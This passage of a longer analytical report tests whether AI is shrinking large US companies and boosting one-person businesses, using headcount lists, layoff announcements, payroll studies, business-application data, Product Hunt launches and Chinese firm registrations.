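| Self-employed people in the household survey | Rise by fewer than 400, if some still call the agency their employer |

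Even without AI, a company could save money by using contractors instead of employees, since it pays no payroll tax or benefits for contractors. US law limits this, because a company that controls how people work generally has to treat them as employees, but enforcement is patchy.

Relabelling would show up in the payments to contractors that companies report to the tax authorities on Form 1099-NEC. Garin and his colleagues used records from this form and its predecessor, Form 1099-MISC, to check self-reported income, because a worker can't alter those records. Companies report employees' pay on a different form, the W-2. If a worker receives a W-2 from a company one year and a 1099-NEC from the same company the next, for a similar amount, the company has probably relabelled her. If she receives 1099-NECs from several companies, or earns her money from customers who don't file them, she is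 more likely to be running a business.

The Census Bureau study *Labor Market Fluidity* found that people who switched between wages and business income generally changed what they did rather than doing the same job under a new label. But the study covers years before generative AI, and a company under pressure to show investors that AI has cut its headcount would have a new reason to take people off the payroll while they do the same job.

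Nobody publishes a regular count of workers who go from a W-2 to a 1099-NEC at the same company. Garin and his colleagues needed an agreement with the tax authorities to see the forms. Companies used to report contractors they paid $600 or more in a year, but Congress raised the threshold to $2,000 for payments from 2026 on, so the total number of forms will drop for reasons unrelated to AI. Counting only people who earn at least $15,000 from one company would avoid that problem and still include all 400 of the agency's new contractors if their pay stayed the same.

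## Whether large companies are shrinking, and whether AI is the cause

Large American companies had slightly fewer employees at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, according to the two most quoted counts. The Fortune 500 employed 30.5 million people in the 2026 edition of the list, 301,049 (1%) fewer than in the 2025 edition (Zillman, 2026, *Record revenues. Record profits. Record revenue per employee*). This was the second consecutive annual decline. Since 1995, when the list first included service companies, its total headcount had otherwise fallen only during or after recessions.

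The other count covers the companies in the S&P 500 share index, whose headcount fell by about 400,000 in 2025, or 1.4%, to 28.1 million. The news column *Big Tech's jobs cuts feel like an economic warning* credits the finding to Michael Hartnett, a strategist at Bank of America, and says this was the first annual fall since 2016. Many companies are on both lists, so the two falls largely overlap.

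Diamandis's ranges would require headcount to fall by about 14% every year until 2035. A fall of 1% could still be the start of a larger decline, but only if companies are actually cutting staff.

### What Walgreens did to the total

Fortune draws up a new list every year, so the listed companies' total headcount can fall without anyone losing a job. In 2026, 22 companies left the list and 22 others replaced them.

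| Group | Effect on total headcount |
|---|---|
| 22 companies that left | −659,640 |
| 22 companies that joined | +317,414 |
| Companies on both lists | +41,177 |
| Total | −301,049 |

The companies on both lists gained staff, so the total fell only because the 22 companies that left employed more people than the 22 that replaced them. Most of the fall came from the pharmacy chain Walgreens Boots Alliance, which had 252,500 employees on the 2025 list and dropped off after the private equity firm Sycamore Partners bought it in August 2025. The sale removed those employees from the total but did not itself end their jobs. If Walgreens had stayed on the list with the same staff, the total would have fallen by roughly 50,000, or less than 0.2%.

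Walgreens also left the S&P 500 that August. If Hartnett added up the employees of whichever companies were in the index at the end of each year, Walgreens would account for more than half of his 400,000.

Newcomers can distort the list too. Two cryptocurrency companies are new to it, Galaxy Digital at number 76 with 700 employees and BitGo at number 278 with 603. Both count towards Metaculus's question about Fortune 500 companies with fewer than 5,000 employees, and they help explain the list's record revenue of $687,094 per employee.

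Dick's Sporting Goods accounted for 31,050 of the gain of 41,177 people among companies on both lists, mainly because it bought the shoe chain Foot Locker, whose staff already had jobs. The other companies grew by about 10,000 people on a total of some 30 million, so their combined headcount barely changed.

### Orgvue's count

Orgvue's *Myths and reality* instead reports a net gain of about 37,000 employees in 2025. Companies that grew added 580,000, and those that shrank lost 543,000. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, took headcounts from the annual reports that listed companies file with the US securities regulator. It used the same 475 companies in every year and left out any that merged with another company on the list.

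Orgvue's figure is almost the same as Fortune's figure for companies on both lists. Fortune's headline total also reflects companies joining and leaving the list, which Orgvue's total excludes. Orgvue's method is better for judging whether AI lets existing companies cut staff, and it is close to the test needed for Diamandis's forecast.

Orgvue's method has its own bias because it starts from companies on the 2026 list. The 475 companies therefore exclude any that did badly enough to fall off the list, and those companies probably cut staff. Private companies that don't file annual reports are also missing. McKinsey, which S&P Global Market Intelligence (2025) ranks as the largest private research and consulting firm, had 43,963 employees in June 2025 and was getting smaller.

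More large companies are cutting headcount than before, which supports the forecast, although others have hired enough to produce a net gain. The share of Orgvue's companies reporting a lower headcount rose from 34% in 2023 to 37% in 2024 and 46% in 2025, when it overtook the share reporting a higher one (43%).

The forecast requires companies to cut staff year after year while their sales grow. In 2025, 23% of the companies in Orgvue's data raised revenue with fewer staff, up from 15% in 2023. Only 7% did so for two years running, and 2% for three.

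Orgvue concludes that hiring is the better route to growth, because companies that added staff raised revenue by 12.4%, against 6.8% for those that grew while cutting staff. This confuses cause and effect, since a company with fast-growing sales usually has to hire. The figures don't show that a company with slow sales would grow faster by hiring. Orgvue also sells tools for the careful planning it recommends in place of large layoffs, which is more a reason to doubt its advice than its figures.

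### Employment by size of firm

Official figures don't show smaller employers growing faster than large companies, which would reduce large companies' share of jobs even if they kept their staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Small firms accounted for half of net job creation* (2026) gives the quarterly change in employment at private firms with fewer than 250 workers and at larger ones. The table adds up these changes, with the last quarter taken from the bureau's later release, *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026). Revisions may change the 2025 totals.

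| Year | Firms with under 250 employees | Firms with 250 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | +4,171,000 | +2,846,000 |
| 2022 | +1,594,000 | +2,242,000 |
| 2023 | +1,070,000 | +613,000 |
| 2024 | +266,000 | +541,000 |
| 2025 | +38,000 | +162,000 |

Hiring nearly stopped at both larger and smaller firms. Over 2024 and 2025, the larger firms added about 70% of the new jobs but had only a little over half of private employment, so their share was growing, if anything.

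When a firm moves from one size class to another, the BLS splits the jobs gained or lost between the classes, while the Census figures move the firm's whole workforce to the new class. If a firm grows from 240 people to 260, for example, the BLS credits nine of the new jobs to the smaller class and eleven to the larger. The BLS figures leave out the self-employed, so they can't show whether former employees are now working alone.

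Figures from the payroll company ADP look much better for tiny employers. According to ADP Research's *The power of mom-and-pops* (2026), businesses with fewer than 20 employees added an average of 43,833 jobs a month in 2025, and without them the country would have lost 110,000 private-sector jobs. These figures could be consistent with the BLS data if firms with 20 to 249 employees did very badly. ADP also calls these employers "establishments", and if it means single locations, a bank branch with eight staff would count as a mom-and-pop. The BLS figures deserve more weight because they come from near-complete unemployment insurance records.

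### Young workers in exposed jobs

Flat totals don't rule out an effect of AI, because companies could be cutting some kinds of staff and adding others. The best evidence on this comes from ADP's monthly payroll records for millions of workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses these records to update a study the same team first published in August 2025.

The study sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, and tracked employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier,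 the gap was 15%. Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the other jobs, so it doesn't mean that nearly a fifth of young people in exposed jobs lost them.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found no widespread job losses across the economy. The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more people left or lost their jobs. Employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and held steady or rose where they mostly use it to help them do the work.

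The three economists think the kind of knowledge a job needs may matter. Young workers lost ground in jobs that depend on rules and facts from textbooks, which AI can reproduce. Experienced workers gained in jobs that depend on practice and on having seen many real cases. So far the people missing out are at the bottom of companies, whereas Ismail expects them to be the coordinators in the middle. Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs fits this pattern better, although the 19% gap is well short of the half he described.

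It is uncertain whether AI caused the gap. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for remote work and for how much higher interest rates hurt each occupation's employers. But it shrinks when they control for education, and part of it appeared before many people used generative AI. It is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and estimates that control for each firm's overall hiring vary considerably with how the researchers set up the calculation. Chandar described the findings as "Correlations, not causal" in *AI and Labor Market Trends* (2026), slides presented to the California Senate in July.

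If companies are shrinking by hiring fewer junior workers, they will shrink slowly. An advertising agency that stops hiring junior designers keeps its senior ones, and its headcount falls only as people retire or leave.

### Job advertisements and what employers report

Job advertisements are consistent with the payroll data. In October 2026, Divya Kirti, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), cited research that found hiring demand had fallen by about 10% in jobs where AI is more useful. But she thought it was more important that employers still want people in these jobs, provided they can use AI to do more, according to Liu (2026), in *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship*.

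Employers often report the opposite effect. The Strada Institute, which studies education and work, surveyed nearly 1,500 of them. For 2025, almost four times as many reported that AI had increased their entry-level hiring as reported a decrease, and for 2026 the ratio was 2.7 to one, according to the staffing firm 4 Corner Resources. These ratios count employers, not jobs. If four small firms each hire one extra junior analyst and one large bank hires 500 fewer, the ratio is four to one in favor of an increase, but total hiring falls by 496. Some managers may also prefer not to say in a survey that they have stopped hiring graduates.

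### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. In 2025, employers cited AI for 54,836 cuts, market and economic conditions for 253,206, and closures for 191,480, according to the firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026).

Employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). They blamed AI for 142,393 of them, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese financial news item on the same data.

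| January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Cuts blamed on AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| Cuts for other reasons | 1,116,127 | 550,117 |
| AI's share | 5% | 21% |

AI's share of job cuts quadrupled partly because cuts for other reasons halved. Government cuts fell by 92%, which accounts for over half of the drop in the total. But the number of cuts blamed on AI also rose by 160%, which the fall in government cuts can't explain.

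Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI vary too much to measure what AI can do. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few big announcements determine each month's figure, and executives choose when to make them and what reason to give.

November's announcements did come from a wider range of companies. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, pointed to consumer goods makers and insurers as well as technology companies, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, or 5% to 9% a year over four years. This plan is among the most ambitious from a company outside technology, but it covers only one part of the company and is still slower than Diamandis's forecast requires of the average company.

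The BLS reported that private employers shed 7.2 million jobs through closures and cutbacks in the last quarter of 2025 and created 7.8 million. The 142,393 cuts over eleven months equal about half of one percent of normal job losses over a period that long.

The count misses companies that shrink by not replacing people who leave, and it includes companies that blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Shareholders give executives a reason to blame AI. When the payments company Block announced in February 2026 that it would cut 40% of its staff because of AI, its shares rose 25%.

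### Goldman Sachs's estimates

Goldman's economists have published several figures that reporters sometimes confuse. In a December 2026 note, Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Their count is based on announcements, much like Challenger's, and has the same weaknesses.

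Dong and Briggs also estimated that construction employment tied to data centers has risen by 319,000 since 2022, compared with the general trend in construction. Subtracting the layoffs figure from this one does not show that AI has created 111,000 jobs, because the layoffs figure excludes jobs that companies left unfilled, and the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished.

An estimate that Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng made in April is a better guide to AI's overall effect. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) explains it. Peng scored each occupation on how easily AI could replace the people in it, then combined the scores with an IMF economists' index of how much AI helps people do a job that still needs them. For instance, customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed to AI, but designers have to visit sites and deal with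 unpredictable problems, so AI is more likely to help them than to replace them.

Peng then estimated how employment had changed in each kind of occupation. By her estimate, AI had reduced payroll growth over the previous year by about 16,000 jobs a month on net and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. Occupations where AI helps people gained about 9,000 jobs a month, which implies that the others lost about 25,000. Peng thought the true net loss was probably smaller, because her method didn't fully count the jobs created by data center construction or by the extra spending that comes from higher productivity.

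By June the estimate had dropped to about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects, according to *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is around 130,000 a year. If the firms that had 500 or more employees in 2022 shrank by 14% in a year, they would lose more than 800,000 jobs a month.

Goldman's figures assume that the scores are right and that nothing else hurt the same occupations at the same time. The bank's August note described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). By October, its economists saw them spreading from technology into finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

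### Other reasons to cut or stop hiring

Companies hired too many people during the pandemic. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet added more than 960,000 jobs between them, according to Sherwood News' *Big Tech isn't hiring like it used to*, and some of their later layoffs reversed this. The reversal has been modest so far. Only two of the five ended 2025 below their highest year-end headcount, and both had higher revenue than in that peak year, according to Poleg's *The Post-Hiring-Boom Scorecard*. Microsoft and Meta have reported lower headcounts in 2026, and Microsoft expects another fall next year, according to HR Dive.

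Interest rates rose sharply from 2022, which made it more expensive to borrow money to expand. ChatGPT appeared the same year, so the effects of AI and higher rates are hard to separate. But Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that the employment gap between young workers in AI-exposed jobs and other young workers kept widening long after rates had peaked. In November 2022, employment of young workers in exposed jobs, relative to other young workers, was also about where it had been before the pandemic, so the later decline can't be just the end of a hiring boom.

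In 2025, employers attributed only 7,908 job cuts to tariffs. Tariffs probably caused more, since a manufacturer facing more expensive parts could have cited economic conditions instead.

Lower immigration could explain why hiring has stalled without a rise in unemployment. When fewer people are looking for work, employers add fewer jobs and unemployment stays low. Payrolls slipped in November 2026, but the unemployment rate fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). If AI were putting many people out of work, unemployment should rise, unless many of them had stopped looking or started businesses.

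AI can also cost people their jobs without doing any of their work. Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $674 billion in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2024 and mostly on AI, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big Tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts!* (2026). A company that spends this much has to find the money somewhere. Executives' explanations for recent large layoffs had more to do with the cost of building AI than with its ability to replace staff, as Cutter (2026) reported in *Has the Era of the Mega-Layoff Arrived?*

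The reason for the cuts matters for the forecast. A company that cuts staff because AI does their work can stay small for good, but one that cuts staff to pay for chips still needs the work done and may have to hire again once the spending slows.

### Block, Amazon and Bank of America

Block comes closest to what Diamandis describes. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that a much smaller team using AI tools "can do more and do it better". On the same day, the company warned in its annual report that the tools might not perform as expected and that it might never make the savings it hoped for.

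Orgvue presents the contrast as a reason to doubt Dorsey. It is a fairly weak reason, because lawyers put all kinds of possible problems into annual reports, and 94% of Orgvue's companies list AI as a risk. Block's cut is real and much faster than 14% a year, but the company would still have to lose 58% of its remaining staff to reach a 75% fall. Nobody will know for a year or two whether it can keep growing without hiring people back.

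Layoff announcements may be a poor guide to total headcount, as Amazon shows. It has been removing layers of management since 2024, and it announced large cuts to its office staff in October 2025 and again in January 2026. Its headcount still grew by 20,000, or 1.3%, in 2025. Some of the people cut in October were probably still on the payroll at the end of the year. But Amazon employs far more people in warehouses than in offices, so it can cut much of its management and still grow.

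Most companies don't mention AI when they explain their restructurings in annual reports. Orgvue found that the companies it studied cited AI or automation in fewer than 10% of the restructurings they reported for 2025, and cost-cutting or simplification in 73%. These reports cover the year before AI's share of announced layoffs jumped, so next year's may look different.

Bank of America is shrinking by not replacing everyone who leaves, a reduction that layoff counts don't include. It had about 213,000 employees at the start of 2026 and about 210,000 by September. Butcher (2026) reports in *Bank of America is only replacing 75% of employees who leave* that about 1,300 people leave each month and the bank hires about 1,000 to replace them, while it doubles its AI budget. Other banks are shrinking at a similar pace. The six largest cut 10,600 jobs in 2025, or about 1%, according to Bloomberg's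 *Wall Street Eliminated 10,600 Jobs Last Year, Most Since 2016* (2026).

If Bank of America shrank by 300 jobs a month, it would be about 15% smaller after nine years. Even if it stopped hiring and a little over 8% of its staff kept leaving each year, it would shrink by only 54% by 2035. A company with that rate of turnover would need large layoffs to shrink by 75% in the same period.

Briggs found that companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off people whose work machines could do (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The absence of an AI layoff wave in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what will happen in the next recession. In November, Goldman expected the current market, with little hiring or firing, to last another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

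Briggs estimates that AI could displace about one in eleven American workers, or roughly 15 million people. If all of them worked for firms with 500 or more employees, those firms would lose about a fifth of their workers.

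## Whether more people are working for themselves, and whether their businesses last

Large companies have barely shrunk so far, but Americans filed a record 5.6 million business applications in 2025 and more than 500,000 a month from April to October 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Applications* (2026). Yet the share of workers who are self-employed has hardly moved.

### Applications before and after ChatGPT

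The table gives monthly averages to the nearest thousand. High-propensity applicants are those the Census Bureau thinks are likely to hire, and some of them also gave a date for their first wages. The last column covers all other applicants and is the best early sign of new one-person businesses. The figures for likely employers come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *High-Propensity Business Applications* (2026) and *Business Applications with Planned Wages* (2026). The totals for 2018–19 and 2026 rely on averages from Duprey's *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (2026).

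| Period | All applications | High-propensity | With planned wages | Not high-propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 292,000 | 111,000 | 41,000 | 182,000 |
| 2021 | 451,000 | 154,000 | 53,000 | 297,000 |
| 2022 | 424,000 | 143,000 | 48,000 | 280,000 |
| 2023 | 457,000 | 153,000 | 52,000 | 303,000 |
| 2024 | 434,000 | 142,000 | 46,000 | 291,000 |
| 2025 | 468,000 | 139,000 | 41,000 | 329,000 |
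| January–October 2026 | 528,000 | 147,000 | 36,000 | 381,000 |

More than half of the rise in business applications came before generative AI. Monthly applications rose by about 131,000 between 2018–19 and 2022, and have risen by another 105,000 since. The big jump came in the summer of 2020, when high-propensity applications went from 79,000 in April to 184,000 in July. According to The Economist's *America has become an entrepreneur's paradise*, people who had lost their jobs in the pandemic were turning to self-employment.

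Business applications from people unlikely to hire rose only 4% between 2022 and 2024, ChatGPT's first two years. They then rose 31% by 2026, while applications from people likely to hire rose 3%. This second wave fits the spread of AI agents better than the first wave fits anything to do with AI, but Duprey points out that Americans had also become more anxious about the economy. The University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment fell from 53.6 to 48.0 in the year to October 2026, although unemployment was only 4.1%. People who fear losing their jobs have a good reason to set up a second income.

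Fewer founders now plan to hire employees. In October 2026, 34,131 business applicants, about 7% of the total, gave a date for first paying wages. Apart from March and April 2020, that is the lowest monthly number since the series began in 2004. The Census Bureau projected that 29,022 of September's 534,947 applications would lead to a business with a payroll within a year. Its projections are slow to reflect changes in founders' hiring habits.

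Comparisons with a single month can make the boom in likely employers look stronger than it is. Fortune (2026) reported a Bank of America Institute finding that applications from likely employers, known as high-propensity applications, were up 15.1% in January 2026 from a year earlier, while applications with planned wages were down 4.4%. But January 2025 was the weakest month for high-propensity applications since December 2020. By October 2026 their year-on-year rise was 3%, and the fall in applications with planned wages had widened to 8%.

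### The household survey over the same years

Americans filed 26.8 million business applications from 2021 to 2025. The number of self-employed people, incorporated or not, rose from 15.0 million in 2015 to 16.5 million in October 2026. Total employment grew about as fast, so the self-employed share of workers stayed at roughly 10%.

The Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council, a trade group, counted 16.8 million full-time self-employed people in 2025, the most this century, according to The Economist. But the workforce has also grown much larger, and the full-time self-employed still make up only a little over 10% of it.

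Business applications can surge without raising the self-employed share. Some applicants never open a business, some were already trading without a tax number, and many keep their jobs. Others replace owners who have quit. In 2023 people unlikely to hire filed about 3.6 million applications, but the number of one-person businesses rose by only about 600,000.

Other counts of freelancers have risen much faster. Futurism's *The Gig Is Up* reports that more than 76 million Americans were freelancing in 2024, up from 64 million in 2023. It puts this at over 36% of the workforce, but 76 million would be around 45%. An increase of 12 million in one year that does not appear in the household survey almost certainly reflects a broad definition or a change of method.

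### Solo applications in industries that use AI

The best American evidence linking AI to one-person businesses comes from Mercatus Center economist Liya Palagashvili, who described it to a Senate subcommittee in July. *AI and the American Workforce* (Palagashvili, 2026) summarizes a longer study of solo-type business applications, meaning those that aren't high-propensity.

She compared two groups of industries, chosen with the help of a Census survey of how many firms use AI. The AI-exposed group is professional services, information, education, and finance and insurance, and the comparison group is construction and wholesale trade. The two groups moved roughly in parallel from 2015 to 2023, including during the pandemic boom, and diverged in 2024.

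| Change | AI-exposed group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Solo-type applications, early 2024 to early 2026 | +26.8% | −0.4% |
| Solo self-employment by industry, after 2024 | +7.9% | −2.1% |
| Solo self-employment by occupation, 2022–23 to 2025 | +20% | Little change |

The second and third rows, like the 10% figure, come from the Current Population Survey, a household survey. Palagashvili counted people who said they were self-employed and had no paid employees. She gave the industry figures in the Hoover Institution podcast. She also compared the ten occupations most exposed to AI, including accountants, economists and management analysts, with the ten least exposed, including roofers and cement masons.

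High-propensity applications, those most likely to lead to businesses with employees, fell by 6.4% in the AI-exposed industries over the two years, so the growth was in applications for businesses that showed no sign of hiring. Among management analysts, a group that includes many consultants, the share working alone rose from 5.6% in 2022–23 to 7.0% in early 2026. Employment in the occupation kept growing, so demand for consultants hadn't collapsed.

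The study's main strength is that it uses two independent sources. Someone who applies for a tax number may never do any business, but someone who tells an interviewer that she works for herself and has no staff is at least trying to do business.

Palagashvili's choice of comparison group is a weakness. In June 2026 the four AI-exposed industries had about 23% of all applications, and construction and wholesale trade had 11%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026). The other two-thirds were in industries in neither group, such as retail, transportation and personal services. Applications from people unlikely to hire rose about 31% across the whole economy between 2024 and 2026. If these applications rose 27% in the AI-exposed industries and not at all in construction and wholesale trade, they must have risen at least as fast in the industries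 Palagashvili left out as in the AI-exposed ones. The growth figures don't cover exactly the same period, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

Construction and wholesale trade may therefore be the exceptions. An online shop can use AI to write listings and answer customers, so growth in retail doesn't rule out an effect of AI, but it makes the contrast between the two groups less informative. The comparison of occupations has a similar problem, because roofers and cement masons also work in construction. Anything that slowed construction, such as high interest rates, could hold down both comparison groups.

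Palagashvili calls her results "descriptive rather than causal" and says she can't rule out other shocks to particular industries. In the podcast, Steven Davis pointed out that the industries most exposed to AI are often the ones where people moved to remote work, which made companies more comfortable paying people they never see in the office. She agreed and suggested that AI might be a second shock. The timing suggests some role for AI, since remote work took off in 2020 and the two groups didn't separate until 2024. But remote work could have had a delayed effect because habits take time to change, and an order to return to the office could also persuade a consultant to leave.

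Davis also asked whether the increase was large enough to matter for the whole economy, which Palagashvili hasn't estimated. The 20% rise in the ten most exposed occupations between 2022–23 and 2025 is about 7.6% a year. If every occupation kept up that pace until 2035, the self-employed share would pass the 15% in the weaker version of the forecast, but the pace is far below the 17–20% a year that Diamandis's ranges require. So far only a few occupations are close to 7.6% a year.

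Palagashvili's work exposes a gap in the payroll evidence on young workers. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues used ADP records, which include only people on an employer's payroll. A graduate who can't find a job as a junior designer and sells designs online instead would be missing from those records, just like one who is unemployed. She has heard students say they would rather start a YouTube channel than keep applying for jobs, but she hasn't yet tested how common this is.

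The Economic Innovation Group compared solo-type applications with the Census Bureau's later count of one-person businesses. In June, Palagashvili said that the group's study was about to come out and that the two series had moved closely together in the past. If they still do, the official count should show a sharp rise once it covers 2025 and 2026. But AI could weaken that relationship if it makes people more willing to apply before they know whether anyone will pay them.

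Nasdaq's new research institute also credits generative AI and coding agents with the boom in solo founders. Applications from one-person firms have risen more than 20% since early 2025, according to Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026). The institute used the same Census data on business applications, so its finding isn't separate evidence that the businesses exist.

### Launches on Product Hunt

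In *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, Kim, Kang and Song (2026) studied the products solo founders make and how well people receive them. Their data covered 160,143 launches between April 2020 and July 2025 on Product Hunt, a website where people present new apps and other digital products. Each launch lists its makers, so the researchers could tell solo founders from teams of two or more.

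Launches rose 40%, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, and had roughly doubled by 2025. Kim and colleagues compared monthly solo and team launches before and after ChatGPT came out. By 2025, solo launches had grown 86% more than team launches relative to 2022. The solo share rose most in categories that teams used to dominate, such as business software and financial technology, which suggests that AI was at least sometimes replacing a co-founder.

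The comparison shows only whether solo founders or teams grew faster. It can't show how many launches AI caused, because both groups got ChatGPT on the same day.

The researchers measured quality by Product Hunt's daily rankings, which combine users' votes with comments and other activity.

| Products ranked | Teams' share before ChatGPT | Teams' share after |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 of the day | 50% | 53% |
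| Top 30 of the day | 38% | 40% |

Teams' share of all products fell by two percentage points. Among the top products, teams of more than three people gained share, especially teams of five or more, while solo founders and pairs lost share. Teams' share of the top 30 rose so little that chance might explain it.

Kim and colleagues also found that most solo launches were "one-shot", meaning that the makers released no update within 12 months. The share rose from 95.1% before ChatGPT to 97% after, more than twice the increase for teams. The increase matters less than the starting level, since almost nobody was releasing updates on Product Hunt before ChatGPT either. Solo products did become more varied, judging by how rarely other launches on the same day had the same combination of tags.

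Votes are a rough measure of a business. A team of five has more friends to ask for votes than someone working alone, and a dull invoicing tool that finished 40th might earn more than the day's winner. It is also uncertain how much solo launches rose. If teams had made a third of launches in 2022, an 86% faster rise in solo launches would have cut the teams' share to about a fifth, a much bigger fall than two points. The two-point figure is an average over the whole period since ChatGPT, but that probably explains only part of the difference.

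The result at the top still fits poorly with Diamandis and Ismail's forecast, because software is where a solo founder should have the best chance of competing with a team, though teams have AI too. But solo founders had nearly half of the top ten places, so the result doesn't show that people working alone can't make good products.

### New firms in China

*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that generative AI caused people to start companies. The researchers used records of more than 12 million firms registered in China between 2021 and 2024, and divided the country into 166,156 hexagons of about five square kilometers each.

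A hexagon counted as strong in AI if anyone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019, on the assumption that people near AI expertise would find uses for the new tools sooner. The researchers compared strong and weak hexagons within the same city during the same quarter, which removes the effect of citywide changes such as a recession or a new subsidy.

After ChatGPT came out, the strong hexagons each gained, on average, about five more new firms a quarter than the weak ones. Across roughly 10,000 strong hexagons, that is about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6.0% of all new firms in China. Small firms, which the researchers define as those with registered capital under 1 million yuan (about $140,000), accounted for the entire increase, while registrations of larger firms fell. The new firms had fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams, and more of their founders were starting a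 company for the first time. Growth was strongest in retail, business services and online platforms.

Cai and colleagues tested whether something other than AI explained the effect. It largely disappeared when they used patents unrelated to AI instead, so the effect isn't just a result of inventive neighborhoods starting more companies. Leaving out Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong made little difference. When they assigned the "strong in AI" label to hexagons at random 100 times, the average effect was close to zero.

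The 6.0% still depends on assuming that the weak hexagons gained nothing from AI. The true figure is higher if AI helped founders everywhere, and lower if some founders registered in an AI district instead of one a few streets away. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so most founders would have relied on Chinese models released in 2023 or later.

"Small" here refers to capital, so a firm with 900,000 yuan and 20 employees would qualify. A revised company law that took effect in July 2024 gives shareholders five years to pay in the capital they promise, so founders had a new reason to register smaller amounts. The comparison within cities removes much of this effect, but not all of it if firms in AI districts used to promise unusually large sums.

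Even if the estimate is accurate, a 6.0% increase in new firms is far smaller than a fivefold one. But the data end in 2024, before AI agents were much use to founders.

### China's one-person companies

Several Chinese cities, including Shanghai, Suzhou and Shenzhen, are trying to attract people who want to run a company alone with AI. They offer cheap or free office space and help with the cost of computing power. High youth unemployment gives the cities a reason to do this, since a graduate who starts a company no longer needs a job.

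Chinese media have widely reported that the country had more than 16 million one-person companies by mid-2025, and that founders registered 2.86 million in the first half of that year, 47% more than a year earlier. Under Chinese law, a one-person company is one with a single shareholder, who may employ any number of people. A factory with one owner and 300 workers can be a one-person company, while a designer working alone may instead register as an individual business, a separate category with well over 100 million members.

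The 47% rise has another explanation besides AI. Until July 2024, a person in China could own only one company of this kind. The revised company law removed the limit, so the figure compares the last six months under the old rule with a period when owners could register more than one. The law also makes a sole owner liable for the company's debts unless she can prove that its assets are separate from her own, which is a serious risk for an owner without a bookkeeper.

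Subsidies make the count of registrations harder to interpret, because some people will register to get the office or the computing credit. Better evidence would be how many of these companies still have customers after the support ends.

### Whether owners make a living

*On the Nature of Entrepreneurship*, a study of US tax and Social Security records, found that self-employed people earn significantly more than employees with similar characteristics, and that their incomes grow faster. Earlier research based on household surveys had suggested that many owners accept lower pay because they enjoy being their own boss. The study found that this motive plays a smaller role.

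The study deliberately focuses on the typical dollar that self-employed people earn rather than the typical self-employed person. If nine designers earn $20,000 each and a tenth earns $820,000, the typical dollar belongs to the tenth, but nine of the ten earn only $20,000. A forecast that many more people will live off their own businesses depends on how people like those nine do. The result also covers people who chose self-employment before generative AI, and those who turn to it after being laid off might do worse.

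Close to half of one-person businesses can't be anybody's main job, and many pay for outside help. Fed Small Business' *2026 Chartbook on Nonemployer Firms* (2026) reports that 38% of businesses without employees had used contract workers in the previous 12 months. When a solo owner pays a freelance accountant, some of the business's revenue becomes part of the accountant's living, so the owner may be living on less of it than it seems.

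There is little evidence yet on whether the new businesses last. About half of new American workplaces with employees close within five years, a rate that has been fairly steady for decades. One-person businesses cost less to start and abandon. Those started in the surge that began in 2025 won't be five years old until 2030 at the earliest.

Goetz, Hyatt and colleagues (2025), in *Business owners and the self-employed*, built a dataset that follows the owners of tens of millions of businesses without employees over time, including their moves between self-employment and wage jobs. Those moves matter as much as closures. Whether a business survives is a poor measure of its owner's success, since a consultant might close hers because a client hired her at twice the income, or keep it open for $1,500 a year.

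### Pushed out or leaving by choice

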